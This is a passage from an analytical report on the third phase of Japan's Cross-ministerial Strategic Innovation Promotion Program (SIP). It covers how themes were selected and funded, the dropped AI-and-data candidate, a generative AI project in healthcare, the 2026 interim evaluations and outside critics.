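The third topic appears in the board's documents only as "InP", which stands for indium phosphide, a compound semiconductor. Miyamoto wanted to mass-produce chips that work at 300 gigahertz, a frequency suited to very fast wireless links. He said only indium phosphide devices could amplify signals at that frequency. The plan was to ship samples by the third year, at first for measuring instruments.

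The chips were an odd fit for a candidate theme on AI and data. Miyamoto presented them as part of the infrastructure for moving data safely, but a faster radio link does not in itself make data safer or AI more reliable. The task force also treated the chips separately from AI. On 14 October, only two months before the hearings, it approved one approach to surveying the AI topics and another for indium phosphide, according to the Cabinet Office's *次期SIP課題候補「AI・データの安全安心な利活用のための基盤技術・ルールの整備」検討タスクフォース（第2回）議事要旨* (2022).

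The topic of protecting AI had drawn no ideas through the RFI, and some task force members thought the field was still too academic and unsettled for a large project. Miyamoto proposed inviting applications without fixing a detailed research plan. This was a reasonable way to handle a young field, but on its form the board asked for clear goals and a schedule for every topic.

The conflict-of-interest rules prevented people from voting for their own funding, but they also made the plan harder to examine by removing much of the relevant expertise from each decision. *次期SIP課題候補「AI・データの安全安心な利活用のための基盤技術・ルールの整備」検討タスクフォース（第5回）議事要旨* (2022), the Cabinet Office's minutes of the task force's meeting on 27 December, records who stayed out of each discussion because their own organisation might receive funding. For the third sub-theme, on chips, Miyamoto, a professor at Tohoku University, an engineer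 from Fujitsu and a researcher from the telecoms company NTT all stepped aside. This left a security executive and the head of a cybersecurity laboratory as the only outside experts, alongside the ministry officials. On secure computation, those two and the NTT researcher stepped aside.

In January the board gave secure computation a B for both its plan and the sum requested. It did not grade the other two topics and referred them to unspecified "other programmes". The Cabinet Office moved secure computation into the quantum theme as a cross-cutting item, and the candidate was no longer a separate theme.

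The board gave no reason for this in the evaluation, where its comments skip from quantum technology to materials. Low grades cannot be the whole explanation, since the learning and work candidate also received two Bs and was kept. The board probably saw three subjects with little in common, one useful to many themes and two that could be funded elsewhere. The expert panel had already discussed secure computation as a shared tool, and the board asked the materials theme to consider common methods for it. Secure computation moved to the quantum theme partly for convenience. It does not need a quantum computer, but the quantum theme was already working on data security.

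SIP therefore began its third phase without a theme devoted to AI, although the plans for robotics, healthcare and several other themes included its use. The board had assessed a particular plan, so its decision is hard to read as a judgement on the importance of AI. Large language models, the most popular AI technology of the following year, were not a main topic of that plan.

### Public comment and the choice of directors

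The Cabinet Office invited comments on extracts from the 14 draft plans from 1 to 21 February 2023. It received 178 comments, according to *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）第３期14課題の「社会実装に向けた戦略及び研究開発計画」案に関する意見募集の結果について* (2023). Quantum technology drew 60, about a third, followed by mobility with 25 and healthcare with 19. Robotics had one, as did learning and work, and materials had none. The ocean theme, where public comment was supposed to check the agency's own research, had eight.

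The comments came too late to affect the choice of themes. According to the Cabinet Office, the plans the board adopted on 16 March were revised to take account of the comments, but the decision does not list the changes.

Some sub-themes did change between the January and March summaries. In January, the food theme included a study of the properties of soy foods and another on how to put its results into practice. By March, these had become a system for designing healthy meals and research on eating habits. In the circular economy theme, a sub-theme on designing products for reuse had become one on a platform for improving and tracking reuse. The board had asked for revisions to both plans, so its objections may have influenced these changes more than the public did.

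The call for permanent PDs ran during the same three weeks. The criteria were much the same as for the PD candidates in 2022. After reviewing applications and holding interviews, the board appointed all 14 PD candidates whose themes had been selected. Miyamoto was the only one of the original 15 without a theme.

The Cabinet Office's account of the selection describes the criteria and procedure but doesn't give the number of applicants, so it is unclear whether anyone competed with the PD candidates. A newcomer would have had three weeks to apply to run a plan that someone else had written and the board had already adopted in draft. In practice, the directors had probably been chosen in May 2022.

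According to Cabinet Office minutes, the board gave final approval to the directors, the plans and the first year's budget at a private one-hour meeting on 16 March. At the same meeting, it decided how to fund the companion programme BRIDGE and heard final reports from two themes of the second phase. Its members must have settled most of these matters beforehand.

### Generative AI in the healthcare theme

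In February 2024, less than a year after the third phase began, SIP launched a large AI project inside the healthcare theme. NCGM, the theme's managing agency, set out the terms in *「統合型ヘルスケアシステムの構築における生成AIの活用」公募要項* (2024). It compared the likely effect of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to that of the industrial revolution, and admitted that the theme's existing topics and teams could not make full use of the technology.

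NCGM argued that Japan should not depend on foreign systems for something as sensitive as medical data. It also saw an advantage in Japan's universal health insurance, which produces unusually complete records. The call had three topics.

| Topic | Funding (billion yen) | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model for medicine in Japanese | 10–12 | 1–3 |
| A medical model that handles images and other data as well as text | 5–7 | 1–3 |
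| Tools for building the models, and applications that use them | about 1 | 3–5 |

If these figures are totals for each topic, the project was worth 16 to 20 billion yen, more than half of the 28 billion yen that SIP had for all 14 themes in fiscal 2023.

The language model had to beat existing ones on Japanese medical benchmarks and do better than earlier methods at several practical tasks. One suggested target was to convert medical information into standard codes more accurately than medical staff do. NCGM suggested that the model that handles images should write more accurate reports on scans than radiologists do. Applicants had to use computing facilities with a data centre in Japan.

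Applications closed on the morning of 22 March, and NCGM planned to hold interviews and announce the results before the end of the month. The researchers then had to finish within fiscal 2024 and could not carry money over. The original candidates had gone through months of study and up to two hearings for five years of funding. The short timetable made sense in such a fast-moving field, but it left little time to test whether the plans were realistic.

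Generative AI has since become a sixth sub-theme of the healthcare theme, listed in the Cabinet Office's *Overview of the 14 Projects of Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)*. It includes the models and applications, as well as a medical data platform to support their continued development.

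## How the money was divided and what evaluations and critics have said

According to the Cabinet Office, SIP's 28 billion yen for fiscal 2023 came from a 55.5 billion yen fund, which provided 38 billion for SIP and BRIDGE (which adds money to ministries' own projects) and the rest for health and medicine. On 16 March 2023, the Governing Board gave 24.556 billion yen to the 14 themes and set aside 853 million for administration. It held another 2.59 billion in reserve, which the Cabinet Office said was for themes that turned out to need more money or had yet to settle their goals.

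### The first year's budget

All sums are in million yen.

| Theme | March 2023 | Added in June | Added in October | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean security | 2,700 | 0 | 150 | 2,850 |
| Quantum technology | 2,650 | 0 | 240 | 2,890 |
| Disaster response | 2,430 | 0 | 175 | 2,605 |
| Healthcare | 2,300 | 0 | 300 | 2,600 |
| Food chain | 2,030 | 0 | 100 | 2,130 |
| Infrastructure management | 2,030 | 0 | 130 | 2,160 |
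| Mobility | 1,850 | 0 | 152 | 2,002 |
| Energy management | 1,720 | 0 | 83 | 1,803 |
| Materials | 1,490 | 0 | 0 | 1,490 |
| Virtual economy | 1,410 | 0 | 90 | 1,500 |
| Robotics | 1,260 | 0 | 68 | 1,328 |
| Circular economy | 1,200 | 0 | 290 | 1,490 |
| Inclusive community | 791 | 339 | 120 | 1,250 |
| Learning and work | 695 | 265 | 0 | 960 |
| **All** | **24,556** | **604** | **1,898** | **27,058** |

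The June money went to the two smallest themes and raised their budgets by about 40 percent. The decision published by the Cabinet Office includes no reason or special conditions for these increases. In January the board had told both teams to settle basic points before spending anything, so it probably released the money once it was more satisfied with their answers.

The October money had stricter terms. In July and August 2023, the team overseeing SIP and an evaluation committee held hearings to check how those running the themes had responded to the board's objections. Those running the themes could also request more money then, under three conditions set by the Cabinet Office. The request had to fit the theme's plan and be essential for answering the board's comments. It had to meet an urgent need that had arisen since the January review, such as one caused by new international rules,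 the war in Ukraine or rising prices. Applicants also had to show that the theme's existing budget could not cover the work. Projects that linked several themes, or their data, earned extra credit.

A new set of grades determined the share of each request that the board would grant: all of it for an S, 90 percent for an A, 70 percent for a B, 50 percent for a C and nothing for a D. Ocean security, circular economy and robotics received an S, while food chain and inclusive community received a C. There were no requests for the learning and work theme or the materials theme. If the board applied the percentages exactly, requests for the other 12 themes totaled about 2.6 billion yen. Only 1.986 billion yen was left in the reserve, so the board could not grant every request in full, regardless of merit. According to the Cabinet Office, 88.5 million yen remained after the October decision.

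These grades are the main public record of the summer's follow-up. The board heard the results on 7 September in a private half-hour meeting with six agenda items. The Cabinet Office minutes show that officials reported on the follow-up but don't include what they said.

### What the sums followed

The grades for the requested sums fit the March budget fairly well. Themes with an A received 2.16 billion yen on average, and those with a B received 1.21 billion. The gap could come from deep cuts to the B requests, since a B on the board's form meant about half the money, or those themes could have asked for less. The January papers do not give the sums requested. The pattern also had exceptions, such as mobility, which had a B but received more than energy management, which had an A.

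Plan grades made almost no difference to how much money themes received. Themes with an A received 1.79 billion yen on average, against 1.69 billion for those with a B. Healthcare had a B and received 2.3 billion yen, nearly three times as much as inclusive community, which had an A.

The number of ideas from the RFI is a somewhat better guide to funding. Ranking the 14 themes by ideas and by money gives fairly similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). But funding was far from proportional to the number of ideas. Quantum technology had 26 ideas and received 2.65 billion yen, while infrastructure had 217 and received 2.03 billion yen.

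Funding in SIP's second phase may also explain the amounts. Judging by their titles, eight of the 14 themes continued a field that SIP was already funding: oceans, quantum technology, disasters, healthcare, food, mobility, energy and materials. These eight received an average of 2.15 billion yen in March, and the other six received an average of 1.23 billion. Some themes started with almost the same sum as their predecessors. The Cabinet Office's *令和5年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023), the programme's budget review sheet, shows that the deep-sea theme had 2.71 billion yen in fiscal 2022, and its successor started with 2.70 billion. Farming and biotechnology had 2.01 billion, and the food chain theme started with 2.03 billion.

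Six of these eight themes also had an A for their requests, so the two explanations cannot be separated. Established fields may well have had larger teams and more equipment to pay for. Even so, starting from a picture of the future seems to have changed the list of themes more than it changed where most of the money went.

### The themes after three years

For the first year's evaluation, the Cabinet Office told reviewers to focus on goals and organisation because there were few results to judge. Each topic faced a harder test in the third year, when it had to pass a stage gate.

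Each managing agency held two reviews beforehand. In the peer review, specialists judged the goals and technical progress. The user review covered who would provide the finished product or service, who would use it, and what they would gain. Under the Cabinet Office's September 2024 plan, a topic would normally end if it had no identifiable users and no prospect of company funding or use in public policy. The other options were to speed up, merge or revise the topic, cut its budget, or move it to BRIDGE, where companies must cover 25 percent of the cost instead of 50 percent.

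The plan also made the matching-fund rule more flexible. Companies would have to meet the 50 percent share across a whole theme rather than for each topic, and they could count staff, equipment and patent costs toward it. The rule would not apply to topics meant for government use, such as work on new regulations.

The board approved the results on 26 February 2026, at a private meeting of just under an hour. It approved the next year's budget plan and the reappointment of the PDs at the same meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *ガバニングボード（第161回） 議事要旨* (2026). The theme grades in the table below come from the Cabinet Office's interim evaluation, and the budgets from its *令和8年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2026).

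| Theme | Grade, February 2026 | Fiscal 2026 budget (million yen) | Change from fiscal 2023 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean security | S | 6,983 | +145% |
| Healthcare | A+ | 2,738 | +5% |
| Circular economy | A+ | 1,759 | +18% |
| Robotics | A+ | 1,324 | 0% |
| Materials | A+ | not listed | – |
| Quantum technology | A | 3,108 | +8% |
| Disaster response | A | 2,743 | +5% |
| Infrastructure management | A | 2,172 | +1% |
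| Food chain | A | 2,096 | −2% |
| Mobility | A | 1,847 | −8% |
| Energy management | A | 1,829 | +1% |
| Virtual economy | A | 1,519 | +1% |
| Inclusive community | A | 1,308 | +5% |
| Learning and work | A | 995 | +4% |

An A is less impressive than it looks, because a theme needed only 60 percent of the points to get one on the six-grade scale. The evaluation committee also doubted some of the evidence. Several peer reviews had based a theme's score on reviewers' hopes for the project or its PD, and the robotics theme had received a warning about this the year before. The ocean theme was the only one to receive an S, although secrecy about some of its technology made it difficult to assess accurately.

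The plan grades of January 2023 were at most somewhat predictive of the 2026 grades. Four of the nine themes whose plans got an A were graded above A in 2026, as was one of the five whose plans got a B.

Ocean security received 23.4 billion yen, about as much as the other 12 funded themes combined. This consists of the theme's 6.983 billion allocation and 16.425 billion carried over from a supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office assigned the carried-over money to preparations for a 2027 trial of raising and processing rare-earth mud near the island of Minamitorishima. The evaluation committee thought the project important but very large for SIP, and advised SIP to concentrate on only some of its topics.

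Most of the other budgets had barely changed in three years, so later funding largely followed the 2023 division. This was partly by design, since topics had guaranteed basic funding until the interim evaluation. But the evaluation did not change the totals much either. Robotics, for example, received an A+, but its budget stayed almost exactly the same as in 2023.

### Topics stopped and themes that left

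The stage gates had more effect inside the themes. In the food theme, the analysis system moved to BRIDGE. Evaluators had been worried about it the previous year. In January 2023, according to the Cabinet Office, the board had asked the team to consider linking that part of the plan with the healthcare and inclusive community themes. In the inclusive community theme, a project on how banks serve older customers left SIP to develop faster elsewhere, and a service for mothers received extra support. The theme also stopped some topics, which the evaluation does not name. The circular economy theme changed some topics and moved others out.

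The materials theme seems to have left SIP altogether. It has no budget for fiscal 2026, and in March its director presented plans for the coming years that described the SIP work in the past tense, according to the Cabinet Office. The evaluators praised the theme for standing on its own after three years, and said that its start-ups had raised more outside money than SIP had invested in them. This looks like an early graduation, and there is still no record of SIP closing a third-phase theme for poor performance.

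### Old weaknesses

Some of the board's objections from January 2023 recurred in later evaluations. In 2026, as in the year before, the evaluators asked the learning and work team to do more on the link between learning and working. They also credited the team with giving the theme a clearer purpose, which was to deal with the effects of a shrinking population.

In 2023, the inclusive community team had to explain what form its results would take in practice. Three years later, the evaluators still wanted more concrete detail about what would continue after SIP, and advised the team to test early whether anyone would pay. In the virtual economy theme, the evaluators found many interesting topics, but said that the researchers were working separately and that society did not yet have a strong need for the technology.

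The use of measurable targets seems to have improved. In 2023 the evaluators criticised four themes for lacking them, and they did not repeat that criticism for any of the four. Across the programme, they found that most goals were ambitious and had indicators, but that teams still needed to say more clearly what they would deliver, when and for whom.

Other problems were new or had grown. The government was spending so much on quantum technology elsewhere that SIP's role had become unclear. The evaluators wanted the robotics theme to change its plan and team to keep up with AI-driven robots. They praised the healthcare theme for taking on medical language models. They said the mobility team should stop relying on one trial per town and turn its results into national guidelines. SIP's earlier phases had a similar problem with trials that did not lead to wider use.

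### What people in the programme thought

In March 2026 the board adopted a separate review of SIP's rules, the Cabinet Office's *SIP第3期 制度中間評価報告* (2026). An 11-person working group prepared it. Most members came from companies and universities, but one, Toshikazu Nambu of Sumitomo Corporation, was also supervising all of SIP for the Cabinet Office.

The group surveyed people involved in SIP between 21 November 2025 and 23 January 2026 and received 166 replies. Of these, 56 came from research leaders, 26 from deputy PDs, 20 from promotion agencies, 18 from Cabinet Office staff, 12 from PDs, 11 from ministries, 10 from project managers and 13 from people in other roles. The review does not give the number of people invited to reply. Nearly all the respondents were involved in the programme, so the survey cannot show the views of rejected applicants or of people whose problems SIP did not take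 up.

| Subject | Appropriate or fairly appropriate | Inappropriate or fairly inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 91% | 9% |
| Setting and changing themes | 86% | 14% |
| Budget | 85% | 15% |
| Length of projects | 81% | 19% |
| Evaluation | 79% | 21% |
| Matching funds | 66% | 34% |

These percentages leave out people who answered that they didn't know. On setting and changing themes, 31 people gave that answer and 90 expressed a view. Between 70 and 80 percent approved of backcasting, the RFI and the feasibility studies. Most criticism of backcasting and the length of the studies came from managers, about a tenth of whom objected.

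Time was the most common complaint about the selection. In every theme, 20 to 30 percent of respondents thought the planning period was unsuitable, though this was a better result than in the second phase's survey. One respondent wrote that slow contracting with the survey company had left only about half a year for the feasibility study, too little to investigate properly. Another said the study had made it possible to think through the budget, the team and the route to market.

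Opposition to matching funds had hardly changed since 2021, and more than half of the promotion agencies objected to how the scheme worked. Between 40 and 50 percent of respondents also called the user reviews unsuitable.

The review has no separate figure for how SIP chose its PDs, but its proposals suggest some dissatisfaction. It proposed that the Cabinet Office look for PDs more widely, including abroad, and that a PD serve at most five years, renewable once. Time spent in similar posts elsewhere could count towards the limit. The review also called for better incentives, more support for PDs from industry, and reconsidering the conflict-of-interest rules. One PD, writing after three years in the post, wanted every academic research leader to share the job with someone responsible for practical use.

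For the next phase, the working group wanted to keep the feasibility studies and spend more time defining the problem after the PD is appointed. Officials would add forecasts of current trends to backcasting, and ministries would agree at the study stage on how a theme fits with their own projects. PDs could take up new problems as they appeared. Projects would last three to five years. Yearly evaluations would be limited to progress checks and advice, and budgets would stay fixed until the interim evaluation, which could change them substantially. The small changes in the 2026 budget suggest that the board would have to be firmer than it has been so far to carry out this last reform.

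### Views from outside

Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at the University of Tokyo, criticised the third phase directly in *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築* (2024), a chapter written for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank. Shiroyama also welcomed the third phase's greater attention to social problems. For instance, SIP's focus had moved from developing self-driving cars to how people should get around.

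Shiroyama first argues that the Cabinet Office should have set the themes more openly. The Japanese public could comment only after the board had chosen them, while the European Union involved citizens in setting the missions of its research programme, Horizon Europe. Shiroyama argues that a mission needs this kind of public legitimacy because it concerns society's problems. The comparison has limits, since the EU's mission boards had a much smaller role once the work began, and Shiroyama does not show that a more open process would have produced different themes.

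The second objection is that Japan gave SIP a separate budget and then had to connect the program to the ministries' own work, whereas the EU used its missions to connect existing research programmes. Shiroyama wants ministries to have a clearer stake in the missions and more responsibility for coordination.

The Cabinet Office's 2026 reviews do not name Shiroyama, but they largely agree with the second point. They recommend earlier agreement with ministries and a clearer place for SIP in national policy. On the first point, they recommend a wider search for PDs and use of the government's lists of priority technologies and industries, but they do not propose a new role for the public in choosing themes.

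The official budget review was much milder. In the 2023 review sheet, the Cabinet Office's review team left the programme as it was, and the space for outside experts' comments was empty. The team told SIP to set suitable goals and consider an outside inspection, and the programme agreed to work on this. The sheet's outcome targets still came from the second phase, so it is little help in judging whether the new themes were good choices.

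Hirasawa (2025), of the Institute for Future Engineering, makes a broader criticism in *STI政策に関する「我が国の基本的課題のレビュー」(13)*, a lecture on Japanese research policy that does not discuss SIP's themes. Hirasawa argues that politicians approve large projects, such as those costing more than 3 billion yen, without proper deliberation, and that officials then manage them loosely and measure their results as a formality. Hirasawa calls for independent specialists to examine risks as well as expected benefits. Over five years, even SIP's smallest theme would cost more than 3 billion yen. The criticism about deliberation fits the third phase poorly because a year of panels and studies preceded it, but the call for independent specialists applies well.
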